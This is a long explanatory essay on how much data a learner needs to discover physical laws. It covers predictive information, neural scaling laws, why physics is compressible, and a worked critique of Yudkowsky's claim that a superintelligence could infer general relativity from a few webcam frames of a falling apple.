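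Predictive information grows **logarithmically**, as (K/2) log₂ N, when a law has a known form with K adjustable numbers and N is the number of observations. The one half appears because the error in an estimate typically shrinks with the square root of N. Each further binary digit of accuracy therefore takes four times as much data, and doubling the data adds half a bit of accuracy per adjustable number. The coin has one unknown number, so the formula gives 5.0 bits for 1,000 flips, close to the number of extra bits Laplace's rule requires.

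Predictive information grows much faster, as a power of N, if more data keep revealing further details to learn. Bialek and colleagues work out the case of a learner estimating a smooth curve that shows how often each value of some quantity occurs, without assuming any formula for the curve. The learner in effect sorts its observations into bins that narrow as data accumulate. The number of useful bins and the predictive information both grow as the square root of N. They expect a higher power for curves in more dimensions. If the power reached one, every observation would bring as much new detail as the last, and the learner could not generalise.

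| | Ten-parameter law | Square-root growth |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive information after 1,000 observations | 50 bits | 32 bits |
| Gain from 1,000 to 2,000 observations | 5 bits | 13 bits |
| Predictive information after 1 million observations | 100 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Gain from 1 million to 2 million observations | 5 bits | 414 bits |

*The square-root column assumes a coefficient of one.*

With the ten-parameter law, the second million observations add only as many bits as the second thousand did. Forecasts of rapid learning require this pattern, and physical laws with a few constants fit it well. Under square-root growth, the second million observations add 414 bits. Each observation still adds less than the one before, but the learner never reaches a point where little is left to learn.

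The table also shows that there is more to learn about the ten-parameter law until about 3,500 observations. For a model with very many parameters, a learner may never reach the corresponding crossover. Bialek and colleagues estimate that a patch of cortex devoted to recognising objects has about five billion connections, while a child whose eyes move three times a second sees at most about a billion examples in ten years. They argue that with fewer examples than connections, the brain must depend on sensible prior expectations. They do not address how much calculation this takes.

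### Which case language falls into

In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter in passages of English to find out how quickly their guesses improved as they saw more of the passage. Wolfgang Hilberg reanalysed the results in 1990 and found that the guesses kept improving slowly, consistent with predictive information that grows as the square root of the passage's length, though his evidence extended only to about 100 letters.

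Later estimates of the power are higher. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) reports a power of about 0.8, estimated by running a compression program on collections of up to billions of words. The figure varies little between languages, including those that do not use an alphabet. At that power, doubling the text multiplies the predictive information by about 1.7.

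In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used neural networks to measure something closely related, how uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word) falls as the network is given more of the preceding text. Their results imply powers of about 0.68 for TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, and 0.74 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Although these measurements cover only a few tens of tokens, the results from people's guesses, a compression program and neural networks all place language in the class where learning continues bit by bit.

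Neural scaling laws are another sign of this. As developers train language models on more data, the models' loss, which measures how badly they predict each token, falls roughly as a power of the amount of data, N. The part of the loss that further learning could remove is what Bialek and colleagues call the learning curve. If predictive information grows as N^0.8, this removable loss should fall as N^(−0.2). For a law with a fixed number of parameters, it would fall faster, as 1/N.

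| | Power by which removable loss falls | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Law with a fixed number of parameters | 1 | 2 times as much |
| Growth as N^0.8 | 0.2 | 32 times |
| TinyStories, theoretical prediction | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Wikipedia articles, theoretical prediction | 0.141 | 136 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues' measurement in 2020 | 0.095 | about 1,500 times |

Cagnetta and colleagues based the two predictions on how fast links between tokens weaken with distance and how fast uncertainty falls with longer context. They estimated the second rate from the losses of trained models, but they did not fit anything to the curve they wanted to predict, that of overall loss against the amount of data. Links between distant words are weak, and a learner needs enough text to tell them from coincidence. In TinyStories, the strongest link between two tokens weakens as the 0.88 power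 of their distance, while the random error in measuring it shrinks as the square root of the amount of data, so using context twice as long takes about 3.4 times as much text. The researchers then calculated how much the longer context should improve predictions. When they trained models on both collections, the loss fell about as fast as predicted.

They tested this with small models and useful contexts of a few sentences, and they say it is an open question whether the theory holds for today's largest models. They also found hints that a different kind of network could learn faster from the same data, so a slow learning curve may partly reflect the learner as well as the world.

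### Many skills of unequal frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation of why the loss falls so slowly. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in separate chunks, or "quanta", each of which the network either has or lacks. Some quanta are useful much more often than others. If the network learns the common ones first, and their frequencies follow a power law, the loss will also fall as a power law. They confirmed this on artificial data sets. They also automatically sorted a language model's behaviour into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the power law the theory requires.

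Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, called Zipf's law, in which the hundredth most common word occurs about a hundredth as often as the most common. Dębowski connects such frequencies to predictive information through a simple model called the Santa Fe process. It generates an endless series of statements, each answering one numbered yes-or-no question. A coin flip permanently fixes each answer, so knowing one answer doesn't help predict the others. Some questions come up far more often than the rest.

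This is like a telephone directory in which people look up some numbers constantly and others almost never. If the frequency of the k-th most common question falls as k^(−1.25), predictive information grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of statements the learner has read. To halve the chance of meeting an unfamiliar question, the learner then has to know 16 times as many answers, which requires reading 32 times as many statements.

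The Santa Fe process also shows how little Solomonoff's bound can guarantee. A short program describes the process completely: choose a question, flip a coin for the answer if the question is new, and otherwise repeat the earlier answer. The bound ensures that a learner will soon predict almost as well as a forecaster who knows this program. But that forecaster doesn't know the coin flips either, and has to learn an endless list of answers, each when it first appears.

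Language skills are unlikely to be as disconnected as the skills in this model, and when skills share parts, learning one makes the next easier to learn. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes evidence that language models learn component tasks before tasks that combine them, and that broad training can supply what a narrow skill requires.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model, in which a network finishes learning one skill before it makes much progress on the next. Its predictions about how model size and training time affect the loss seem closer to published results than those of the quanta model. But both models imply that the loss would not fall as a power law if skill frequencies followed the simplest form of Zipf's law, whereas researchers observe that it does fall as a power law. Dębowski likewise finds that the quanta model,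 combined with his figure for language, predicts a faster fall than Kaplan and colleagues measured, though he cautions that the two figures come from very different amounts of text.

A power law in the loss also doesn't show, by itself, that there is a long list of separate facts to learn. Cagnetta and colleagues cite 2026 experiments by Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues, who found power-law scaling in networks trained on random walks, even though those data had no explicit power law. The measurements of text are stronger evidence that language has a long tail of things to learn, because they agree across several kinds of model and a compression program. But they concern what people write, which includes names, dates and customs, so a system could need endless text to predict the next word and much less data to learn mechanics.

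There is less evidence about images. Bialek and colleagues think the data reaching the senses probably contains ever-growing predictive information. They point out that the part of the visual cortex serving the centre of gaze has nearly 30,000 neurons for each light-sensitive cell in the eye, far more than it should need to represent the current picture. They speculate that it also stores what the past implies about the future, which might explain the number. Goldblum and colleagues found that the labels on photographs compress well, but a label captures only a tiny part of what a photograph contains.

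### Learners with limited computation

A learner that knows a short rule may still have to learn many particulars. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. A learner with unlimited computation could apply the rule and predict every later state exactly. A learner with limited computation would do better to learn about the objects that emerge, such as "gliders", small patterns that move across the grid. Its knowledge of these objects could take up far more space than the rule that produces them.

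Finzi and colleagues call this kind of knowledge epiplexity. Their definition resembles Grünwald's two-part description, which states a hypothesis and then uses it to describe the data, but it allows only descriptions that the learner can use within a fixed amount of computation. Epiplexity is the length of the hypothesis in the shortest such description. The rest of the description covers what looks random to that learner. A file of randomly generated passwords has almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing to learn beyond the passwords themselves.

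The area between a network's training loss curve and the curve's final level gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. Bialek and colleagues obtain predictive information in much the same way, by adding up the learning curve, but their ideal learner has unlimited computation. Finzi and colleagues use their measure to help explain why training on text prepares networks for a wider range of tasks than training on images. They caution that it measures how much structure a network has learned and doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task.

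When a learner can do only a limited amount of computation, the order of the data can also affect how much it learns. Language models learn English better from left to right, even though a text in principle contains the same total information read forwards or backwards.

Board games have short, exact rules, but players still face a wide range of positions. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that the frequencies of positions in AlphaZero's games of Connect Four and Pentago follow a power law, with a few positions coming up constantly and a great many coming up rarely. A player with unlimited computation could work out the best move in every position from the rules. AlphaZero has limited computation, so it has to store what it has learned about these positions in a large network. For this reason, Finzi and colleagues reject the idea that it has learned almost nothing beyond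 the rules.

AlphaZero could generate its own games, so it got this knowledge through computation. A system that does not know the rules, or lacks the computing power to run them, has to get the same knowledge from observations.

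## Which features of physical law make its data easy to learn?

Laws with only a few adjustable numbers are the easiest to learn, because a learner has few values to estimate. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2017) tries to explain why physics supplies so many such laws. It starts with greyscale pictures of a million pixels, each in one of 256 shades. There are 256^1,000,000 possible pictures, and a completely general rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate probability for each one, yet neural networks manage with thousands or millions of parameters. The paper argues that physics generates only a minute share of all imaginable data, and that the rules behind this share closely resemble the rules that networks can represent with few parameters.

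### Counting the parameters of a magnet

A ten-by-ten grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A general rule for how often each one occurs would need about that many separate numbers. Physicists need far fewer because they calculate the probabilities from a formula for the energy. At a given temperature, an arrangement's probability falls exponentially as its energy rises. Lin and colleagues extend this to data of any kind by treating −ln p, the negative logarithm of a probability, as an energy.

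The most general energy formula for the grid has one term for every group of magnets, from single magnets, pairs and trios up to all 100 together. In physics, though, the terms usually have low order, meaning that none multiplies more than a few quantities together. Lin and colleagues put the usual limit between two and four, and it is four in the standard model of particle physics. One reason is that a short polynomial approximates almost any smooth formula well when disturbances are small. Another is that the sum of many small independent influences tends to follow a bell curve, for which −ln p is quadratic. If the grid's formula stops at pairs, it needs a constant, 100 numbers for single magnets and 4,950 for pairs.

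Physical influences are also local, meaning that things directly affect only their neighbours. Only 180 of the 4,950 pairs are neighbours, so the other pairs can be left out. Finally, the laws have symmetries. If the same law holds at every place and in both directions, all 180 neighbouring pairs share one number and all 100 single magnets share another.

| Assumption added | Numbers needed for 100 magnets | Numbers needed for 10,000 magnets |
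|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰ |
| No term covers more than two magnets | 5,051 | 50,005,001 |
| Only neighbours interact | 281 | 29,801 |
| The law is the same everywhere and in both directions | 3 | 3 |

Lin and colleagues do a similar count for air pressures recorded by a microphone. A quadratic model of 1,000 readings has 501,501 parameters. If only neighboring readings interact, the number falls to 2,000, and if the same rule also applies at every moment, it falls to 3. By comparison, the standard model of particle physics has 32 parameters.

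Symmetry also makes each observation more useful. One snapshot of the small grid contains 180 neighbouring pairs, and a learner with the symmetry built in can use all of them to estimate a single number. Without it, the learner has to estimate 180 numbers from one observation each, and may need up to 180 times as many snapshots to reach the same accuracy.

These savings depend on observing the right quantities. Lin and colleagues warn that if some of the magnets are hidden, or if the instrument mixes their readings, the data will usually follow a much more complicated formula. Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017), in *Compressibility, Laws of Nature, Initial Conditions and Complexity*, consider finding suitable variables the main effort in building a theory of any complicated phenomenon. A pendulum's angle and velocity together determine its next angle, but the angle alone does not, because the pendulum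 could be swinging either way. Floris Takens showed how to recover a full set of variables from a long record of one. According to Chibbaro and Vulpiani, his method requires knowing beforehand that the system is deterministic, and in practice it fails if the system's long-run behaviour has more than about five or six dimensions.

### Hierarchy and depth

Physical data often come from a series of simple steps. For example, the Planck satellite mapped the oldest light in the universe. About ten cosmological numbers determine some 10,000 numbers describing how uneven the early universe was, and these shape a sky pattern of 100 million numbers. The satellite recorded this pattern, mixed with radio noise from our galaxy and its instruments, as about a trillion numbers. Each step has a manageable description even though the final data set is huge. Random noise destroys some information, but Lin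 and colleagues prove that an analyst can work back one step at a time without losing any more information.

A deep network, which passes its input through many layers of artificial neurons, can mirror such a series of steps. Lin and colleagues use multiplication to show how many neurons the layers can save. Four neurons are enough to multiply two numbers u and v, because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv, and a neuron with a smoothly curved response can approximate squaring. A deep network can multiply 32 numbers in five rounds by multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on. This takes no more than 4n neurons for n numbers, or 128 for 32 numbers. A network with a single hidden layer, where all the neurons work side by side on the original inputs, needs 2ⁿ neurons, or about 4.3 billion. Depth helps less if every input is 0 or 1, because a single neuron can then multiply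 any number of them by checking whether they are all 1.

*Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general result for functions that combine their inputs in small steps, much as a knockout tournament reduces eight players to one winner through seven two-player matches. The "curse of dimensionality" is the exponential growth in the required network size as the number of inputs rises. For n inputs and an error of at most ε, a shallow network needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) neurons, where m measures how smooth the function is. A deep network with the same structure as the tournament needs only about (n − 1)ε^(−2/m). With eight inputs, an error of 0.1 and m = 1, the shallow network needs 100 million neurons and the deep network needs 700, leaving out constant factors.

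Poggio and colleagues also tested whether locality or symmetry helps more, using a standard set of small photographs. One network applied the same detectors at every position in the picture, which builds in the symmetry, while another learned separate detectors for each position. Both combined neighbouring points layer by layer, and both clearly outperformed networks without these local connections. The researchers conclude that deep networks get their exponential advantage from locality rather than symmetry.

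These theorems concern the number of neurons, not the number of examples, so they do not show that learning takes little data. Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), provides some of the missing theory. Favero shows that idealised, infinitely wide versions of networks designed for images can avoid the curse of dimensionality if what they have to learn is local. He also studies artificial data in which large features consist of smaller ones, as sentences consist of phrases and words. The number of examples needed to learn these data grows as a polynomial in the size of each input. If it grew as the cube, for example, doubling the size would take eight times as many examples, whereas exponential growth would square the number.

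Diffusion models generate images and text by gradually removing noise. Favero's theory also predicts an abrupt change during this process, which he observed for both images and text. This is evidence that real images and language have a layered structure, but not that they are as simple as his artificial data. Requirements that grow polynomially can still be very large, since the cube of a million is 10¹⁸.

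### Physics or the brain?

Poggio and colleagues doubt that physics explains why so many practical problems break down into local steps. They point out that the steps described by Lin and colleagues need not each be local, so their own theorems do not support that explanation. They also argue that local laws can generate any behaviour a computer can. The Game of Life has a purely local rule, but on a large enough grid it can carry out any computation, including ones with no shortcut.

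Poggio and colleagues conjecture that the explanation lies in the brain. A nerve cell cannot connect to every point of an image, so brains have to work in local steps and reuse the same parts. These methods only need to be good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution. People may then mostly ask questions that such a brain can handle, and describe the world in language that reflects its wiring. Poggio and colleagues say that neither the argument from physics nor the one from neuroscience is rigorous yet.

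If their conjecture is the whole explanation, success at recognising faces or understanding speech is weak evidence of how easily a machine could learn subjects that no animal had to deal with. The Planck data count against that view, because no animal's survival depended on ancient microwaves, yet physicists can work back from a trillion measurements of them to about ten numbers. However, physicists chose to study those microwaves partly because they knew how to do the calculations. The two explanations are also compatible, since local methods would not have been good enough for animals to survive in a world where distant, unrelated things constantly affected one another.

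### Why large-scale behaviour needs few details

Even a system with a vast number of parts can be easy to predict at large scales. Lin and colleagues give the example of predicting whether Alice will burn her finger on a liquid. One could use the positions and speeds of some 10²³ particles, but the temperature alone is nearly as good. Physicists call a theory that uses only such large-scale quantities an effective theory.

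Lin and colleagues use a simplified model of images to show how fine details come to matter less as an image gets coarser. The model's energy formula has terms for brightness, for how steeply brightness changes from point to point, for how quickly that slope changes, and so on without end. Averaging each ten-by-ten block of pixels into one produces a coarser image that follows a formula of the same form with different coefficients. The coefficient for brightness becomes 100 times larger and the one for slope stays the same. The next shrinks to a hundredth of its value, and the one after that to a ten-thousandth. After a round or two of averaging, only the brightness and slope terms make much difference.

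When large-scale behavior depends on only a few features of the underlying law, the behavior is easier to predict, but the law is harder to discover. Suppose a particle hops along a line once a second, moving at most two places either way. A law for these hops consists of five probabilities that add up to one, so it has four free numbers. After 10,000 hops, the particle's position follows a bell curve that depends almost entirely on two quantities, the average hop and the variance, which measures how widely the hops are spread around that average.

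| | Stays put | Moves one place | Moves two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law A | 50% | 25% each way | Never |
| Law B | 80% | 5% each way | 5% each way |

Both laws have an average hop of zero and a variance of one half. After 10,000 hops, both give a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 71 places. An observer could tell the laws apart after watching a few dozen individual hops, but would need to observe about 100 million particles if they saw only where each one ended up after 10,000 hops. Similarly, in models with many parameters, the data can determine a few combinations of parameters accurately and leave the rest almost undetermined.

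An AI could therefore predict where such particles will spread without knowing which law governs them, but it could not easily work out the law from where they end up. Effective theories also exist only for certain questions. Lin and colleagues stress that one must choose what to predict before deciding which details to discard. Averaging works for temperature, but an average over the letters of DNA would not reveal the single changed letter that can cause sickle-cell disease.

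### Noise and compression

The physicist Ernst Mach saw laws as a way of saving effort. Instead of listing how far light bends for every angle at which it enters water, we can write down a short equation and one number for water. Wigner was puzzled that such laws hold far beyond the observations that first suggested them. Newton could check his law of gravitation only to within about 4 per cent, but later measurements confirmed it to better than one part in a million, which is about 15 more binary digits of agreement. This is strong evidence that gravity follows a short rule, but it doesn't show how many other subjects do, or that the world as a whole is compressible.

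The philosopher James McAllister, in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, argued in 2003 that laws do not compress observations at all. Raw readings include the effects of dirt, friction, vibration and other disturbances, which follow no pattern. Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, discusses one of his examples, Johann Balmer's 1884 formula for the wavelengths of light given off by hydrogen:

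λ = Bn² / (n² − 4)

With a single constant B, the formula gives a series of wavelengths, one for each whole number n above 2. It matched Balmer's data to within one part in 40,000. McAllister called this impressive but argued that the formula was not a compression of the data, because it did not reproduce the measurements exactly.

However, a description can list the digits that its rule doesn't supply. A formula this accurate supplies about 14 bits of each wavelength. If the formula and its constant took 115 bits to write down, they would save space from the ninth wavelength onwards. Wheeler reports that Twardy, Gardner and Dowe gave this kind of reply in 2005. They cited dozens of papers, on subjects ranging from protein structure to wildfires, that compress real data by stating a pattern and then listing how far each reading departs from it.

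McAllister's response, *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data* (2005), objected that an infinite set of data would still leave an infinite list of departures from the law. Wheeler answers that nobody has shown the universe to contain infinite data. But the objection fails even if it does, because the law shortens the record of each reading. The scattered readings of the falling ball take 3 bits each instead of 17, no matter how many there are. The lack of pattern in the departures doesn't count against the law either. The most compressed description of anything is itself incompressible, as the Carnegie Mellon University lecture slides *Randomness and Algorithmic Information* explain, so once a law has captured all the pattern in the data, what remains should look random.

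McAllister also argued that raw data pass statistical tests for randomness. Wheeler points out that they fail the simplest test, which requires every digit to be equally common. Measured quantities begin with a 1 about 30 per cent of the time and with a 9 less than 5 per cent of the time. The digits of π pass one of the other tests, even though a short program can print them.

McAllister has a better argument, which is that the disturbances differ every time someone repeats an experiment, so no single rule covers every detail of every pendulum. Wheeler responds with Rule 30, a program studied by the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. It colours each cell in a row according to the colours of the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Starting from one black cell, it produces a pattern that looks disorderly up close, although a one-line rule generates all of it. The universe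 might likewise have a short description even if most observations of small parts of it do not.

Wheeler concedes that scientists only ever see small parts of the universe. They use "lossy" laws, such as the usual formula for a pendulum's swing, which is short because it leaves out air resistance and wear. An AI would also have to learn from a small part, so a short program for the whole universe would not by itself make the AI's observations easy to compress. Chibbaro and Vulpiani add that initial conditions are usually incompressible, which in chaotic systems makes the data incompressible too, even if the laws are known.

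### The regularities that science found

Famous laws are also a biased sample of what scientists have studied. Balmer and Newton are well known because they found simple rules, while people who looked for one and failed rarely appear in textbooks. Chibbaro and Vulpiani say that scientists know the governing laws precisely only in a few lucky cases, mainly in physics. In ecology, biology and many applied sciences, scientists have to combine intuition with experimental data. Scientists also adjust the data. Balmer, for example, later used his formula to correct earlier measurements, which made the record look more regular than the original readings.

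This bias may mean that the known laws are not typical, but they still describe real regularities rather than lucky finds in patternless data. By the count in the Carnegie Mellon University slides, at most one in 2^8,500 tables as long as the one for the ball can be compressed to half its length, so nobody could find one by searching through random tables.

Adriaans, in *The philosophy of learning*, argues that any universe in which we can compute must produce data that are easy to compress. If so, the existence of people who can do science guarantees some regularity, but not much in any particular subject. For example, a brain needs reliable chemistry to store memories and reason, but it could have that even if every disease had to be learned separately.

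A fairer test would be to choose many questions before knowing whether their answers follow a pattern, then count how many do. The data tables that Goldblum and colleagues compressed come closer to this than a list of famous laws, though they are not a representative sample either.

The world may also be more regular than the scientific record suggests. The wavelengths of hydrogen's visible spectral lines looked like separate facts until Balmer found a formula for them. A better learner might find formulas in data that people have given up on, just as the output of a pseudorandom generator looks random but is predictable to someone with the key.

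## How much physics could be inferred from a few video frames?

In *That Alien Message*, his 2008 essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky makes an unusually specific prediction of how much a better learner could infer from very little data. He imagines a "Bayesian superintelligence", one that revises its hypotheses by Bayes' rule, watching a falling apple through a webcam. He claims that by the third frame it would have invented general relativity, which might rank below Newtonian mechanics but would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

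Yudkowsky's reason is that the physics of our universe is "not that complicated in an absolute sense". He adds that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann invented the necessary geometry before Einstein used it. The claim is much weaker in a summary on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum. According to that summary, a huge team of physicists and cryptographers could deduce principles "on the order of Galilean gravity" (roughly, that falling things accelerate at a constant rate) from one or two frames.

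### The story behind the claim

Most of the essay is a story about a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and people record the changes as 1s and 0s. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half. The bits fall into groups of 32, and the message nearly repeats every 16,384 bits, so people arrange it as a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. Neighbouring cells are similar, as they would be in a picture, but the similarity is stronger along the rows than down the columns, which a flat picture would not explain.

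After years of work, two theories remain. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton like the Game of Life. To check that the theories do more than fit known data, researchers show talented students only the first 32 rows, about 524,000 bits, and test how well the students' models predict the other 224 rows, about 3.7 million bits.

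A second grid arrives ten years later. It fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. Physicists who have seen only its first 32 rows write equations of motion that predict the rest well. The third grid shows how the motion changes, and the physicists have to revise their equations heavily. The fourth adds little, and later grids look almost exactly as expected.

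Testing a theory on unseen rows is sound, because one that only reproduced the first rows would fail. But Yudkowsky wrote the story, so he decided that the analysis would succeed. His researchers have a decade to study each grid, and they can use all the mathematics and physics that their civilisation has already worked out.

### Measuring g frame by frame

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and locates the apple to within 1 millimetre. The apple falls 10.9 millimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. The learner calculates this difference by adding the first and third positions and subtracting twice the second. The three position errors combine to √(1² + 2² + 1²), or about 2.4 millimetres, so the learner can estimate g to within about 22 per cent from three frames.

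For N frames taken τ seconds apart, with a position error of σ, the error in the fitted acceleration is

(σ/τ²) √(720 / (N(N² − 1)(N² − 4))).

| Frames | Error in g | Bits about g gained from the next frame |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.14% | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.05% | 0.12 |

*One bit halves the error.*

These figures depend on the assumption that the acceleration is constant. Testing that assumption requires at least four frames, because some constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly.

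At the Earth's surface, the effects of relativity on gravity are of order gR/c², or about 7 parts in 10 billion, where R is the Earth's radius and c is the speed of light. Over the 4.6 metres that the apple falls in 30 frames, that amounts to about 3 nanometres, while the camera's error is a million nanometres. Averaging over repeated drops could reduce the error in g to the same fraction, but it would take about 500 billion drops, or some 16,000 years of continuous dropping. Even then, the more exact value of g would not help the learner choose between the two theories, because both can accommodate any measured value.

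Thirty frames of the apple's position shift the odds between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity by less than a billionth of a bit, which leaves the learner's odds practically unchanged. For general relativity to be a serious hypothesis by the third frame, either the learner must already have favoured it before the video or the frames must contain evidence other than the apple's fall.

### Many theories fit the same frames

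A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined Yudkowsky's claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), taking it to mean that the frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable and general relativity fairly probable. Yudkowsky might mean only that the AI would think of the equations, but then the frames would hardly matter, because a Solomonoff learner gives every computable theory some weight before it sees any data.

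One of titotal's objections is that later frames mostly repeat what earlier ones showed, and the shrinking gains in the table support this. More pixels don't necessarily help, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records no more about the world than a cheap one.

The strongest objection to the claim is that many theories fit the same frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The ground might exert the same pull on everything, or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. Two apples falling side by side even seem to be evidence against Newton's theory of gravity, since they speed up together without visibly moving towards each other. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the learner has to assume an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture.

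titotal argues that Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, counts heavily against such an object. Measured in bits, though, a huge mass costs little to describe, because writing 10²⁵ takes only a few characters. What makes the theory expensive is that it has more parts than the data can use. The gravitational constant, the Earth's mass and its radius affect the apple only through one combination, GM/R², which equals g. A rule stating that everything accelerates downwards at g is shorter and fits just as well. Nor can the learner check that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Gravity strengthens by only about 1.4 parts per million over the apple's 4.6-metre fall, while 30 frames measure it to within 500 parts per million.

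The spaceship theory resembles Einstein's. *Is Gravity Force* (2020) describes how Einstein compared gravity to standing in an elevator pulled upwards at constant acceleration. The floor pushes on the passenger just as it would if the elevator were at rest on Earth. This equivalence is the starting point of general relativity, so a learner that thought of the spaceship would have taken a step towards the theory. But the equivalence means that nobody can tell the two situations apart by observing a small enough region for a short enough time. If general relativity is true, a brief video of one apple is therefore a poor source of evidence for it.

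The apple and the grass in titotal's illustrations are computer-generated. Neither program contained Newton's or Einstein's law of gravity, so a learner that deduced those laws from the pictures would have been wrong about where the pictures came from. Some commenters on the post replied that the artists had copied real apples and grass, so the pictures still carried traces of real physics. That may be true, but the learner would first have to work out that the pictures were copies of real objects.

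### Forces too small for a webcam

To detect the attraction between ordinary objects, an experimenter has to shut out everything else that moves them. titotal illustrates this with two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart, but the post makes the acceleration about ten times too small. Newton's law gives

F = Gm²/r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1² / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing by 0.1 kilograms gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared.

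| | titotal's post | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Force on each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² N | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² N |
| Acceleration | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance moved in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they collide, if nothing else acts on them | 5 days | about 30 hours |

Even after the correction, the webcam isn't precise enough to detect the attraction between the apples. A movement of 1.3 nanometres is about 750,000 times smaller than the webcam's 1-millimetre error. The post also estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, more than 7 billion times the attraction. Averaging many videos might not remove the effect of the breeze, because two nearby apples could change the airflow in a way that pushes them together.

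Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory using a 160-kilogram ball, a balance sensitive to tiny twisting forces, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. As titotal points out, nobody could run this experiment by accident. An AI able to choose its own experiments could build the apparatus, but the AI in Yudkowsky's example can only watch video.

The evidence for general relativity from Mercury and the 1919 eclipse also came from special observations that a webcam pointed at an apple could not make. The standard value for the unexplained shift in Mercury's closest point to the Sun is 43 arcseconds a century (titotal gives 38), or about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit. Astronomers needed centuries of telescope records to establish it. Measuring how much the Sun bends starlight, which is at most 1.75 arcseconds, required photographs taken during an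 eclipse.

### Is general relativity a short theory?

If the frames cannot separate Newton from Einstein, their relative standing depends on the prior. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, defended Einstein's prospects in the discussion of titotal's post. Both theories predict nearly the same attraction between everyday objects, so observing it gives no reason to prefer Newton's. People treat Newton's theory as the default, Byrnes argued, perhaps only because they learn it first and find its mathematics easier. In standard notation, Einstein's field equations fit on one line:

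R_μν − ½Rg_μν + Λg_μν = κT_μν

The symbols on the left describe the curvature of space and time, and T_μν describes the matter and energy present. A mind that had spent the equivalent of many lifetimes studying curved geometry might find it as natural as people find flat space. Byrnes suggested that counting symbols is unfair to Einstein if the count takes flat space for granted but requires curved space to be defined.

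titotal replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols and is much easier to program. A simulation of a falling apple would not use either theory, since a constant downward force looks the same and takes less work. Byrnes answered that this confuses a theory's simplicity with the cost of calculating its predictions. Physicists regard the theory of the force that binds quarks together as elegant because its equation is short, even though they often cannot solve it. A Solomonoff learner would side with Byrnes here, while a learner that used the speed prior, which also counts running time, would lean towards titotal's view.

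Byrnes and titotal came closer to agreement on the role of the learner's prior knowledge. General relativity extends special relativity, which grew out of Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and evidence about the speed of light. Someone who already has those theories, as Einstein did, can reasonably see general relativity as the simplest way to reconcile gravity with them. titotal accepted this but pointed out that a learner with three frames does not have those theories. Byrnes agreed that general relativity is much more natural for someone with strong evidence for special relativity, and said he was deliberately not defending the three-frame claim.

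Nobody in the exchange calculated the length of either theory in bits, even though 20 extra bits would cut a theory's prior weight by a factor of about a million.

### What else is in the picture

A real video contains much more than the apple's position. Even titotal grants that two frames of a slightly rotating apple might reveal a third dimension. As the apple turns, marks near the centre of the image move further than marks near the edge, and some marks disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite side. A solid object turning in three dimensions would explain all of these changes.

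Other participants in the discussion looked for evidence in the light captured by the frames. Shadows and highlights show where the light comes from, and water drops on the apple show how it bends. If the learner could recover the light's full spectrum, it might recognise the characteristic spectrum of hot objects, which set physicists on the path to quantum theory. It might also work towards Maxwell's equations, and from there to relativity. Light is a more promising route to relativity than the apple's fall, since relativity has measurable effects on light and electricity but hardly any on a dropped apple.

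Most of that method wouldn't work with an ordinary webcam, which records only the amounts of light that pass through red, green and blue filters at each pixel. Very different spectra can produce the same three numbers, and the learner doesn't know which wavelengths the filters admit. One defender conceded that deriving physics from such an image seemed substantially harder than deriving it with a spectrograph, an instrument that separates light by wavelength. The discussion's strongest argument for rich scenes therefore depends on giving the learner a better instrument than a webcam.

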